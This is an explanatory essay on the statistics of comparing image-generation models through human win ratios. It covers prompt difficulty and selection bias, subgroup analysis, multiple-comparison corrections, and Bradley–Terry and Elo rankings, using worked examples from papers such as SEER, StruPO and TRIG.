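Having people check the images that models produce is more reliable. Kamath and colleagues did this for the original GenEval, with three people judging whether each image matched its prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, succeeded on 42.5% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, succeeded on 93.1%. The same prompts went from hard to easy in three years, so a difficulty label should include its date and the names of the models used to determine it.

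GenEval's own software gave Gemini only 75.4%, because the software had trouble recognizing objects in newer models' images. Sorting prompts by these automatic scores would have labeled some of them hard when only the scoring was wrong. Human checks avoid this problem, but people can find a prompt hard to judge even when it isn't hard for a model to draw, as with the Irn-Bru bottle.

### Sorting by model scores: the Hard Case subset

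The third rule is to run a model and keep the prompts it does badly on. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, used a version of this rule to test a training method that gives an image model separate feedback on each atom of a prompt. They compared it with a version of the older Flow-GRPO method that gives each image one overall score. They trained two open models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, with each method and tested them on GenEval 2, using software to score the images.

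Some of the 800 prompts were already too easy. Before any extra training, FLUX.2-dev averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on 150 of them (18.8%), and Qwen-Image-2512 did so on 93 (11.6%). Such prompts are called saturated, because hardly any room for improvement is left. If s is the share of saturated prompts and all methods do equally well on them, then

overall difference = (1 − s) × difference on the other prompts

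With s at 0.188, a five-point gain on the other prompts appears as a gain of 4.1 points overall.

Saturated prompts also dilute a win ratio. When both images are correct, judges asked which one follows the prompt better can only guess, and their guesses pull the ratio toward 0.5, as careless clicks do. With 18.8% of prompts saturated, a ratio of 0.60 on the rest falls to 0.581 overall, and detecting the preference takes about 400 independent judgments instead of 263. This affects only the criterion on which the prompts are saturated, since two images that both follow the prompt perfectly can still differ greatly in beauty.

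Prompts that don't really ask for an image also hide differences between models. After Arena filtered out about 15% of its prompts, including a request for a plain-text résumé, the strongest models' scores rose and the weakest models' scores fell.

To avoid saturated prompts, Yu and Lu had the original FLUX.2-dev generate 64 images for each of the 800 prompts. They kept the 100 prompts whose scores varied most from image to image. From those, they kept the 50 with the lowest average score and called them the Hard Case subset. They fixed the list before training and used it for both models.

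The 50 prompts are ones on which FLUX.2-dev is unreliable, not the hardest ones. If an image could only pass or fail, and passed with probability p, the variance would be p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails. GenEval 2 scores are finer than pass or fail, but the effect is similar, so the first step removes prompts that the model almost never gets right as well as those it almost always gets right. The remaining prompts are a sensible place to look for the effects of training, but they are "hard" in a narrower sense than the name suggests.

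On the Hard Case subset, CAST's gain over the original model was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times for Qwen-Image-2512. On all 800 prompts, the published scores give ratios of about 2.0 and 1.8. CAST may have a larger advantage on the hard prompts with Qwen-Image-2512, but an average over 50 prompts is much noisier than one over 800, and a ratio of two small gains is noisier still. Saturated prompts can't explain the jump from 1.8 to 3.07, because they shrink both methods' gains by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

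A prompt set can also be too hard to separate models. The best image generator that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied every requirement on only 23.9% of the *GenOlympiad* prompts it was scored on, and several open models did so on less than 2%. When both models fail on almost every prompt, judges asked about prompt-following usually see two wrong images, which are no more useful for comparing the models than two right ones. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark provides little information about weaker models, or about any model's performance on easy prompts.

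### The risks of selecting by failure

Choosing prompts on which one model failed can make that model look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, a model sometimes fails by chance on a prompt it usually handles well, and it would probably do better on a second attempt, an effect called regression to the mean. Second, every model has its own weak spots, and a list of one model's failures contains more of that model's weak spots than of its opponent's.

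An example separates the two effects. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and model B 50%, and the figures are reversed on the other half. A correct image always beats an incorrect one, and anything else is a tie. The models are then equally good overall, and A's win ratio over all prompts is 0.50. If a researcher generates one image per prompt with A and keeps only the prompts on which A fails, five-sixths of these come from the half on which A is weaker.

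| Comparison | A's win ratio |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.50 |
| A's failures, using the same failed images | 0.08 |
| A's failures, using new images | 0.37 |

A can't win any comparison with its failed images, so its win ratio is above zero only because of ties when B fails too. Generating new images removes the effect of bad luck in the original images and raises the ratio to 0.37, but not to 0.50, because B still tends to do better on these prompts.

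Generating more images per prompt before selecting prompts reduces the effect of luck but can make the second problem worse. With 64 images per prompt, the researcher could identify A's weak half almost perfectly. If the list contained only those prompts, A's ratio with new images would be 0.30.

Yu and Lu avoided the first problem by using the scores of the 64 images only to choose prompts. If they had reused those scores as the original model's result, any retrained version would probably have seemed to improve, even if training had changed nothing. The second problem remains for FLUX.2-dev, because the subset contains prompts that model handles badly. A retrained version that was no better overall, but weak on different prompts, would tend to beat the original there. This matters less when comparing CAST with Flow-GRPO, because both started from the same model. It also affects the results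 for Qwen-Image-2512 less, because that model was not used to choose the prompts.

Selecting prompts using failures from both models is fairer when the models are unrelated. In the example, suppose each model attempts every prompt once, and only the prompts on which A, B or both failed are kept. New images generated for those prompts again give a win ratio of 0.50. A content rule fixed in advance avoids selecting on either model's failures, but it may leave more saturated prompts in the set.

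## What do results for separate prompt groups show?

A win ratio for one group of prompts shows how two models compare on that kind of prompt, which an overall ratio can hide. The group ratio is less precise because it uses only some of the votes, and it doesn't measure how good either model's images are. These points apply to *Endogenous Reprompting*, which reports human win ratios for a training method called SEER on familiar and unfamiliar, simple and hard instructions.

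### SEER's task and test set

Each test case combines a short prompt, such as "an empty swing set", with an instruction, such as "Make the object look scary, yet undeniably cute". The model has to rewrite the prompt so that the resulting image follows the instruction but still shows a recognizable swing set.

The researchers started with Harmon, a fairly small model that can interpret and generate images, and trained it on 300 pairs of prompts and instructions. First, the model learned to judge which of two images follows an instruction better. Then it practiced rewriting prompts, earning a reward whenever it judged the image from its new prompt to be better than one made by joining the prompt and the instruction. The researchers didn't retrain the parts that draw the image, so that any gain would come from better prompts.

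The test set has 40 instructions. Half are in-distribution (ID), meaning here that the instruction appeared in SEER's training data but the accompanying prompt did not. The other half are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that neither appeared. Simple instructions name a visible change, such as carving the object out of ice. Hard ones, such as "Make this image more memorable", require the model to infer what to change. The ratio of simple to hard instructions is 2 to 3.

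"Unfamiliar" has a narrow meaning here. One OOD instruction asks for 8-bit pixel art, which may well have appeared in Harmon's earlier training data. Another, "Make the object look menacing and scary, yet undeniably cute", adds two words to an instruction from the training set. The labels also apply only to SEER, not to its opponents.

Six judges compared how well SEER's image and an opponent's satisfied the instruction, without knowing which was which and with the order shuffled.

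### Two different contests

The researchers compared SEER with five opponents in each of two tests. In the first, other programs rewrote the prompts, and SEER's own generator drew all the images. In the second, the opponents were other complete systems, each using its own generator.

| Opponent | Total | ID simple | ID hard | OOD simple | OOD hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other prompt-writers** | | | | | |
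| BeautifulPrompt | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| PromptEnhancer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| **Complete systems** | | | | | |
| Harmon before SEER training | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Bagel | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
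| Bagel-Think | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Show-o2 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The first comparison measures how well prompts suit one generator. SEER was trained with that generator, while GPT-5.2 and the others were not. Its win ratio of 0.68 against GPT-5.2 is good evidence that this training helped, but not that SEER would write better prompts for a different generator. SEER's prompts were also the shortest, averaging 23 words, compared with 31 to 153 for the others. Length alone can't explain the results, since PromptEnhancer wrote the longest prompts but did better than BeautifulPrompt, which averaged 55 words.

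SEER's win over Bagel in the second contest is impressive because SEER has only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Bagel has 14 billion, but the ratio can't show whether the win came from a better prompt or a better generator. The comparison with the original Harmon is the easiest to interpret because the two differ only in the new training. SEER's ratio against Harmon was 0.85 on both familiar and unfamiliar instructions, so there is no sign that the benefit was limited to instructions it was trained on.

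### The total depends on the mix of prompts

An overall win ratio is an average of the group ratios, with each group weighted by its share of the test cases. Against Bagel-Think, a version of Bagel that reasons before it draws, the calculation is

0.2 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.69

The weights reflect how the researchers composed the test set, not how people use image models. If all of someone's instructions were new to SEER and 80% of them were simple, the expected ratio would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.66, or 0.57. For someone who gave only hard instructions from the training set, it would be 0.86. All 40 group ratios in the table are above 0.5, so if we take them at face value, SEER's overall ratio would be above 0.5 for any mix of these groups.

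In other studies, the winner depends on the mix of prompts. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested StruPO, a program that edits prompts before they reach an image generator. The paper compared it with VisualPrompter, among other methods, which looks for content missing from an image and revises the prompt to fix it. Fifteen judges compared how well the images matched the original prompt, and the majority decided each pair. On 2,000 prompts from Lexica, a source of prompts for AI art, StruPO won 39%, tied 32% and lost 29% against VisualPrompter, a win ratio of 0.55. On 2,000 plain captions of photographs from the COCO collection, it won 31%, tied 33% and lost 36%, a ratio of 0.475.

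If w is the share of Lexica prompts, then

StruPO's win ratio = 0.55 × w + 0.475 × (1 − w)

An even mix of Lexica prompts and captions gives a win ratio of 0.51, a narrow win for StruPO. With one Lexica prompt for every four captions, the ratio is 0.49 and VisualPrompter wins. The two are level when a third of the prompts come from Lexica. Only the mix of prompts differs between these cases, so which program is better overall depends on the prompts a user expects to write.

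Differences in prompt mix can also mislead readers who compare totals from separate studies. Suppose model A has a win ratio of 0.70 on simple prompts and 0.50 on hard ones, and model B has 0.65 and 0.45 against the same opponent. A is better on both groups. But if A's test is 20% simple prompts and B's is 80%, A's total is 0.54 and B's is 0.61. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Using the same prompt group weights to calculate both totals removes it.

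Public voting sites have the same problem, because visitors choose the prompts and an ordinary leaderboard averages over whatever they submit. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 votes on 53 chatbots from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. About 30% of the prompts were about software or AI, and visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry". None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The researchers built a tool that lets users choose and weight categories and see the resulting ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to predict a separate ranking for each prompt.

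For image models, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the mix of easy and hard prompts on voting sites can hide a model's systematic weaknesses. But rankings don't always change much between prompt categories. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) scored 11 image generators on how faithfully they followed 310 demanding prompts, using a checklist of questions for each prompt. The same three systems led in five of the seven categories, and the same two trailed in all seven. This is probably due in part to overlap, since 92.6% of the prompts belonged to more than one category.

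### Is SEER's lead larger on hard prompts?

The researchers say SEER's advantage is often larger on hard instructions than on simple ones. The table covers ten opponents, each with ID and OOD instructions, which gives 20 comparisons between simple and hard instructions. SEER's ratio is higher on hard instructions in 16 of them, equal in one and lower in three.

All three exceptions are on OOD instructions. The largest is against BLIP3-o, where the ratio falls from 0.93 on simple instructions to 0.76 on hard ones. Averaged over the ten opponents, the ratio is higher on hard instructions than on simple ones by 0.13 for ID but only 0.02 for OOD. The pattern therefore appears mostly on instructions that SEER was trained on.

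Sixteen out of 20 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten opponents faced the same instructions. If SEER happened to produce a few poor images for the simple ID instructions, and judges saw those images in every contest, its ratio would drop against all ten opponents at once, and those ten results would not be independent evidence because they share the same images and judges.

### A higher ratio may mean a worse opponent

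A win ratio on hard prompts can rise even when a model handles them badly. Suppose again that a correct image always beats an incorrect one and anything else is a tie. If model A succeeds with probability a and model B with probability b, independently of each other, then

A's win ratio = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

A model's win ratio on a group of prompts depends only on the gap between its success rate and the other model's. If model A succeeds on 90% of simple prompts and model B on 80%, A's win ratio is 0.55. If A succeeds on 50% of hard prompts and B on 10%, A's ratio rises to 0.70. The 0.70 doesn't show that A is good at hard prompts, since A fails on half of them.

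*Endogenous Reprompting* attributes SEER's results against larger systems mainly to its "robustness" on hard instructions. The win ratios don't establish this, though it may be right. SEER scored 0.64 against Bagel on simple ID instructions and 0.86 on hard ones, which could mean that SEER did well on the hard ones or that Bagel did badly. The researchers also chose the test instructions without checking that the model could carry them out, so some may be too hard for both systems. The share of images in each group that carried out the instruction would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it.

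Ye and colleagues grouped the Lexica prompts by the number of relations in each prompt, such as one object standing on another. They reported wins, ties and losses for each group, which give the win ratios below.

| StruPO's opponent | 1 relation (807 prompts) | 2 relations (694) | 3 or more (499) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| VisualPrompter | 0.53 | 0.545 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 0.515 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

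Against all three opponents, the ratios rise with the number of relations in the prompt. Ties also become rarer, which pushes a ratio away from 0.5. This doesn't fully explain the rise, because the ratio against Promptist still increases when ties are dropped, from 0.55 with one relation to 0.62 with three or more.

Software found about 70% of the requested relations in StruPO's images in every prompt group. So StruPO didn't get better at drawing relations as its lead grew, and its images as a whole probably got worse, since each extra relation is another chance to make a mistake. Its lead probably grew because the added complexity made the opponents' images worse by a larger amount.

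Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by also asking judges whether each image followed the instruction. The answers show whether a prompt group is hard for both models, and the win ratio shows which model does better on it.

### How uncertain are SEER's ratios?

The paper doesn't give the number of image pairs the judges compared, but a separate test of how accurately SEER's model judges images itself gives a clue. On ID instructions, the model's accuracy was 1.00 for simple cases and 0.93 for hard ones, which matches 20 out of 20 and 28 out of 30 correct answers. On OOD instructions, it was 0.85 and 0.90, which matches 17 out of 20 and 27 out of 30. The accuracies of two less trained versions of the model also fit groups of 20 simple and 30 hard cases.

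The smallest total that fits all these figures, with equal halves and the stated mix, is 100 cases. One case per instruction would give only eight simple cases in each half, and no whole number divided by eight rounds to 0.85. The human comparison presumably used the same 100 cases, which would give 600 votes against each opponent, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

The precision of the results depends on how much the votes overlap. SEER's closest contest was against Gemini 3, where its overall ratio was 0.61.

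| Assumption | Independent judgments | 95% interval for 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote is independent | 600 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Votes on the same case have a correlation of 0.4 | 200 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Each case counts once | 100 | 0.51–0.71 |
| Each instruction counts once | 40 | 0.46–0.76 |

The first row is too optimistic because it ignores clustering. The second uses the level of agreement that earlier seemed realistic for image comparisons. The last applies if the outcome depends almost entirely on the instruction, so that a second prompt with the same instruction adds no information. The truth is probably between the second and last rows, which makes a real preference for SEER over Gemini 3 likely but not certain. None of the rows accounts for the small number of judges.

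The paper reports that SEER beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin, with a p-value below 0.001 against the original Harmon and below 0.05 for the ratio of 0.61. It doesn't name the test. If the researchers had treated 600 votes as independent, the p-value for 0.61 would have been less than one in a million, and they would probably have reported a stricter threshold than 0.05. Counting each of 100 cases once gives about 0.03, so they may have used a test of that kind. With 40 independent judgments, the p-value is about 0.16.

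The group ratios are much less certain than the totals. On simple ID instructions, SEER's ratio against Gemini 3 was 0.51. The interval would run from 0.42 to 0.60 even if all 120 votes were independent, and from 0.29 to 0.73 if each of the 20 cases counted as a single observation. This result can't be distinguished from 0.5, but it doesn't rule out a strong preference for either system.

Reweighting carries this uncertainty into the new total. For someone whose instructions are mostly simple and unfamiliar, the figure of 0.57 against Bagel-Think relies heavily on 20 cases. With a correlation of 0.4, its interval is about 0.45 to 0.70. SEER clearly leads Bagel-Think on the original mix, but it may not lead for this user.

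### Testing the difference between two groups

Two prompt groups can have nearly the same win ratio even if only one differs significantly from 0.5. Suppose a study collects 500 independent votes, 250 on simple prompts and 250 on hard ones. Model A's ratio is 0.56 on the simple prompts, with a p-value of 0.058 when tested against 0.5, and 0.57 on the hard ones, with a p-value of 0.027. Only the second p-value is below 0.05, but the ratios are so close that it would be misleading to report that A wins on hard prompts but not on simple ones.

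This mistake is easy to make even in a well-planned study. If a study has 80% power to detect the overall preference, each half of the data has only about 50% power. So when the preference is equally strong in both halves, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one half shows a significant result. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated medical trials in which a treatment worked equally well for two groups of patients. Testing each group separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of the trials, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect. Testing the difference between the groups directly gave a false positive in 5% of the trials, as expected.

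To test the difference, subtract one ratio from the other and calculate

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

Against Gemini 3 on ID instructions, SEER's win ratio was 0.51 on simple instructions and 0.71 on hard ones, a difference of 0.20. There were 20 simple and 30 hard cases, with six votes per case. If votes on the same case have a correlation of 0.4, they are equivalent to about 40 and 60 independent votes. The standard error of the difference is then 0.098, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the true difference may be large or almost zero.

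The researchers illustrate SEER's strength on hard instructions with two other comparisons, both OOD. Against PromptEnhancer, the ratios are 0.70 and 0.74, a difference smaller than its standard error even if every vote was independent. Against Bagel, they are 0.63 and 0.79, which is 1.7 standard errors apart assuming a correlation of 0.4, and so not significant. The reversal against BLIP3-o is 2.5 standard errors on the same assumption, so the evidence for this exception is stronger than for either example.

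StruPO's results on Lexica and COCO are far more conclusive. Its win ratios against VisualPrompter on the two prompt sets differ by only 0.075, but each comes from 2,000 prompts, so the difference is nearly six standard errors.

### Why a difference needs four times the data

Suppose a study divides n independent votes equally between two groups. Near an even split, each group's ratio has a standard error of 0.5/√(n/2). The formula above then gives a standard error of 1/√n for the difference, which is twice the 0.5/√n for the overall ratio. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting a difference between the groups takes four times as many judgments as detecting an overall margin of the same size. For 90% power,

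n = 10.5/D²

where D is the difference between the two groups' ratios. A difference of 0.10 takes about 1,050 judgments in all, while an overall margin of 0.10 takes 263.

Detecting a difference between groups takes more judgments when the groups are unequal in size. If only 10% of the prompts are hard, detecting the same difference takes 2.8 times as many judgments as it would with equal halves. SEER's 40/60 split requires only about 4% more. SEER's judges also all voted on both groups, which helps because a judge who generally favors SEER raises both ratios, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

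Most differences between groups are also smaller than the overall margin. Andrew Gelman used half that margin as a typical figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). For example, if the overall ratio is 0.60, the margin over 0.50 is 0.10, and two groups with ratios of 0.575 and 0.625 differ by 0.05. Halving the size of the effect multiplies the required sample size by another factor of four, which gives the 16 in the title. A study with 80% power to detect the overall margin then has 10% power to detect the difference between groups. The few studies that find a significant difference overestimate it by a factor of more than three on average.

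Gelman acknowledges in the discussion below the post that assuming a difference half as large as the overall margin is only a rule of thumb. Detecting a difference as large as the overall margin takes four times the data needed to detect the margin itself. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), Brookes's team found that a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has 29% power for a difference of that size. For generative models, the difference can be larger still. StruPO's win ratios against VisualPrompter on Lexica and COCO average 0.5125 but differ by 0.075, which is six times the overall margin of 0.0125. A study can therefore find a clear difference between groups even when its overall result is close to 0.5.

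Researchers also need to decide how to measure the difference between prompt groups. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a paper on medical trials, warns that this choice can change the result of the test. From simple to hard ID instructions, SEER's win ratio rises by 0.20 against Gemini 3 and by 0.12 against the original Harmon. But its odds, which are wins divided by losses with ties split equally, rise by about the same factor in both cases, from 1.0 to 2.4 against Gemini 3 (roughly 2.4-fold) and from 3.5 to 9 against Harmon (roughly 2.5-fold). The difference in win ratios is more useful for predicting how often users will prefer SEER's images on a given mix of prompts, because the overall win ratio is an average of the groups' win ratios.

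### Looking at many groups

Given enough prompt groups, some will show different results by chance. ISIS-2, a trial with more than 17,000 patients, showed conclusively that aspirin saves lives after a suspected heart attack. To illustrate how unreliable results for separate groups can be, the trial's researchers divided the patients by astrological sign. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths among those who took it and 147 among those who didn't. For Capricorns, it appeared to halve deaths.

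If no real differences exist and a study runs k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 19% for four independent tests and 64% for 20, the number of simple–hard comparisons in the SEER table. The SEER comparisons aren't independent, so 64% is only a rough guide.

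The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference must be about three standard errors from zero to be significant. If votes on the same case have a correlation of 0.4, none of SEER's 20 differences is that large. The largest, between 0.63 and 0.86 against Bagel-Think, is 2.6 standard errors. SEER may well have a larger lead on hard instructions, but this test set is too small to establish it against any single opponent.

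Ye and colleagues handled this better by running one test for each of the three opponents, rather than testing each group against an even split. They tested whether StruPO's results improved steadily as the number of relations increased. They then applied Holm's correction, which here multiplied the smallest p-value by three and the next by two. The corrected values were 0.019, 0.026 and 0.028, all below 0.05. The researchers regrouped existing votes but used the same groups as in their software-based analysis, which left less room to pick whichever grouping looked best.

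The correction matters even more on a voting site with many models and topics. Jung and colleagues sorted prompts into 53 mid-level categories and compared each model's win rate in a category with its rate everywhere else. Testing all 53 models in all 53 categories would take 2,809 tests, and chance alone would make about 140 of them significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would instead require a difference of about 4.3 standard errors. The most extreme result easily exceeds that threshold. The model MiniMax-M1 won 138 mathematics contests and lost 30, a win rate more than eight standard errors from its usual one.

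Some of the researchers' results for narrower groups are less certain. They also divided the prompts into 400 topics, and MiniMax-M1 won 92% of its contests in advanced number theory, 4.2 standard errors above its usual rate. That is below the threshold of about 4.7 that would apply with 53 models and 400 topics. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sorted human votes into ten categories and found that most models had a wide range of plausible ranks on prompts that fit none of them.

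### Fixing the groups and weights beforehand

Researchers who choose groups after seeing the votes can nearly always find one that favors their model. They should fix the rule for sorting prompts before collecting votes, and label any later grouping as exploratory. Peto recommends specifying one comparison in advance and predicting its direction. For SEER, the prediction could have been that its win ratio, averaged over the opponents, would be higher on hard OOD instructions than on simple ones. A long list of planned comparisons gives less protection, since some will still succeed by chance.

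The overall win ratio depends on how much weight each prompt group gets. Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can move the overall ratio anywhere between the lowest and highest group ratios. Ideally, the weights reflect how often the intended users write each kind of prompt, which a company can estimate from a random sample of its users' prompts. Without such data, researchers can publish the ratio and number of votes for every group so that readers can apply their own weights.

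The number of prompts per group doesn't have to match the weights. Suppose 90% of real prompts are simple and 10% are hard. A study with equal numbers of each needs far fewer judgments to detect a difference between the groups than a study with the real mix. But after reweighting to the real mix, it needs 64% more judgments to measure the overall ratio as precisely. Equal groups are therefore better for testing whether difficulty matters, while the real mix is better for finding out which model users prefer.

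When a group is small, the overall result is often a better guide to it than the group's own ratio. Peto recommends this approach for medical trials. A compromise is to move each group's ratio part of the way towards the overall ratio. Jung and colleagues used a method of this kind, which in effect adds imaginary votes to each group. For example, SEER's ratio of 0.51 against Gemini 3 on simple ID instructions carries about as much information as 40 independent votes, if votes on the same case have a correlation of 0.4. Adding 40 imaginary votes at the overall ratio of 0.61 moves the estimate to 0.56. The right number of imaginary votes depends on how much groups usually differ. For StruPO, whose results on captions and art prompts clearly differ, it should be small compared with the number of real votes.

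A difference that nobody predicted needs a new study, designed to test it and large enough to detect it. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends the same for medicine. For SEER's reversal against BLIP3-o, that would mean writing new simple and hard instructions and collecting new votes. If the true difference is about 0.17, the formula above gives roughly 360 independent judgments, or 180 new cases if each case counts as two judgments. That is nearly four times the 50 OOD cases in the original test.

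## Can win ratios against different opponents be combined into a ranking?

A win ratio applies only to the opponent it was measured against. If model A has a ratio of 0.60 against B, and C has 0.70 against D, these ratios don't show how A compares with C. Comparing every pair of ten models gives 45 ratios, so researchers usually combine them into one score per model and rank the models by that score. The scores reliably separate models that differ clearly. When models are close in quality, their order can depend on chance, the choice of prompts and how many private attempts each developer had.

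The simplest score is a model's average win ratio over all its opponents. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, a paper on measuring how realistic the textures in AI images look, used it to rank eight image generators and two sets of real photographs. The generators' averages were near or below 0.5, partly because their opponents included the photographs. Leaving the photographs out would bring the generators' mean to 0.5 without any change to the images. A model's average can also rise if it is compared with weak opponents more often than its rivals are.

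### One strength score per model

The Bradley–Terry model deals with both problems by taking the strength of each opponent into account. It gives every model a positive strength s and predicts

A's win ratio against B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A has a win ratio of 0.6 against B, and B has a win ratio of 0.7 against C. Strengths of 21, 14 and 6 fit both results, since 21/(21 + 14) = 0.6 and 14/(14 + 6) = 0.7. A's win ratio against C should then be 21/(21 + 6), or about 0.78, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the proportions between the strengths matter, so doubling all three gives the same win ratios.

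With many models, no set of strengths fits every ratio exactly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. At those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model that wins half of its comparisons against strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one that wins half against weak opponents.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the scale of the Elo system, which ranks chess players:

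score = 400 × log₁₀(s) + constant

In the example, A leads B by 70.4 points and B leads C by 147.2, so A leads C by 217.6. The constant added to every score is arbitrary, so only the gap between two scores on the same leaderboard, not a single score such as 1,200, predicts how often one model will beat another.

| Lead in points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted win ratio | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

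The original Elo method instead adjusts both players' scores after every game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was and on a chosen setting. The latest results therefore count most, which suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but makes little sense for a model that doesn't change. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a guide to a leaderboard for synthetic speech, explains that a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported on a comparison of ranking methods in which Elo rankings depended heavily on the chosen settings. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best option for large datasets with comparisons spread evenly across models. Many sites now use Bradley–Terry but still call the result an "Elo score".

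### When preferences go in a circle

A single score per model can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles can arise even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equally large groups of judges with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the preferred model in each pair has a win ratio of two thirds. The groups could also be three kinds of prompt, such as portraits, logos and landscapes, all judged by the same people.

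If every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts a win ratio of 0.5 for every pair. A reader would conclude that people like the models equally, although each group has a clear favorite and no pair is close to an even split.

Uneven data makes this worse. If researchers compare only A with B and B with C, the formula predicts a win ratio of 0.8 for A against C, when the true ratio is 0.33. If they compare all three pairs but collect 80% of the votes on A against B, A ranks first and B last, about 98 points apart. If they collect 80% on B against C, B ranks first. The final table would not show that the winner depended on how the votes were divided among the pairs.

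### How often does this happen with real votes?

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) used public votes to check several assumptions about ordering. One dataset, from the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena), covers eight text-to-image models, and two others come from the research group TIGER-Lab. All four assumptions below would hold if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, apart from exact ties.

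| Assumption | Arena, images | TIGER-Lab, images | TIGER-Lab, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model beats all the others | holds | holds | holds |
| If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | fails | holds | fails |
| A also beats C by at least the smaller of those two margins | fails | fails | fails |
| A also beats C by at least the larger of those two margins | fails | fails | fails |

The failures on Arena's image data are tiny, which makes them less of a problem for rankings. The top model beat the other seven with win ratios of 0.60 to 0.74. The cycle is among three lower-ranked models, called B, C and D because their names are no longer available. B beat D at 0.52, D beat C at 0.52, and C beat B at 0.51. Distinguishing ratios this close to 0.5 from a tie takes thousands of judgments, and Gharat and colleagues counted anything above 0.50 as a win.

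Chance could easily have produced this cycle. Models B, C, D and E were all within 0.02 of an even split with each other. If three models are equally good, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. These four models form four groups of three, so chance alone would produce one cycle on average.

The failures also do little harm to predictions. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 28 published ratios, with every pair counted equally, reproduces each ratio to within 0.03. It puts the top model about 80 points ahead of the next and places B, C, D and E within about 7 points of each other. The results are best read as one winner, a four-way tie and three weaker models.

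The TIGER-Lab results are harder to interpret because they include any set of models in which every pair had at least one comparison, so some ratios may depend on very few votes. This weakens the evidence for both the cycles in the video data and the consistent order in the image data.

Finding the best model doesn't require a full ranking. Gharat and colleagues developed a method that assumes only that one model beats all the others. Some models cost more to run, so the method rules out each weaker model mainly by comparing it with the opponent that beats it most clearly relative to the cost of the comparison. On Arena's image data, taking prices into account saved about 4%, which was too little to distinguish from chance in their simulations.

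### Would another group of judges give the same order?

In the human study in *TRIG*, each of the 24 participants made 200 comparisons, choosing the image with the more realistic texture or declaring a tie. Xu and colleagues ranked the image sources by average win ratio and by Bradley–Terry score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.983. They say this covers the eight generators, but 0.983 fits nine sources with one pair of neighbors swapped between the rankings.

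This agreement is expected, because the simple average and Bradley–Terry always give the same order when every pair meets equally often. The study chose its pairs at random, so each pair met roughly the same number of times. The correlation therefore shows that the simple average is good enough when the matches are balanced, but not that Bradley–Terry predicts individual win ratios well.

The more useful test was to split the participants at random into two groups of 12, rank the sources separately in each group, and repeat this 2,000 times. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.917. A ranking from half the participants is noisier than one from all of them, and a standard correction for this raises the estimate to 0.957, or 0.937 for the generators alone. The 4,800 pairs contained 9,509 different images, so the two groups saw almost entirely different images. The ranking is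 therefore fairly stable across people and images.

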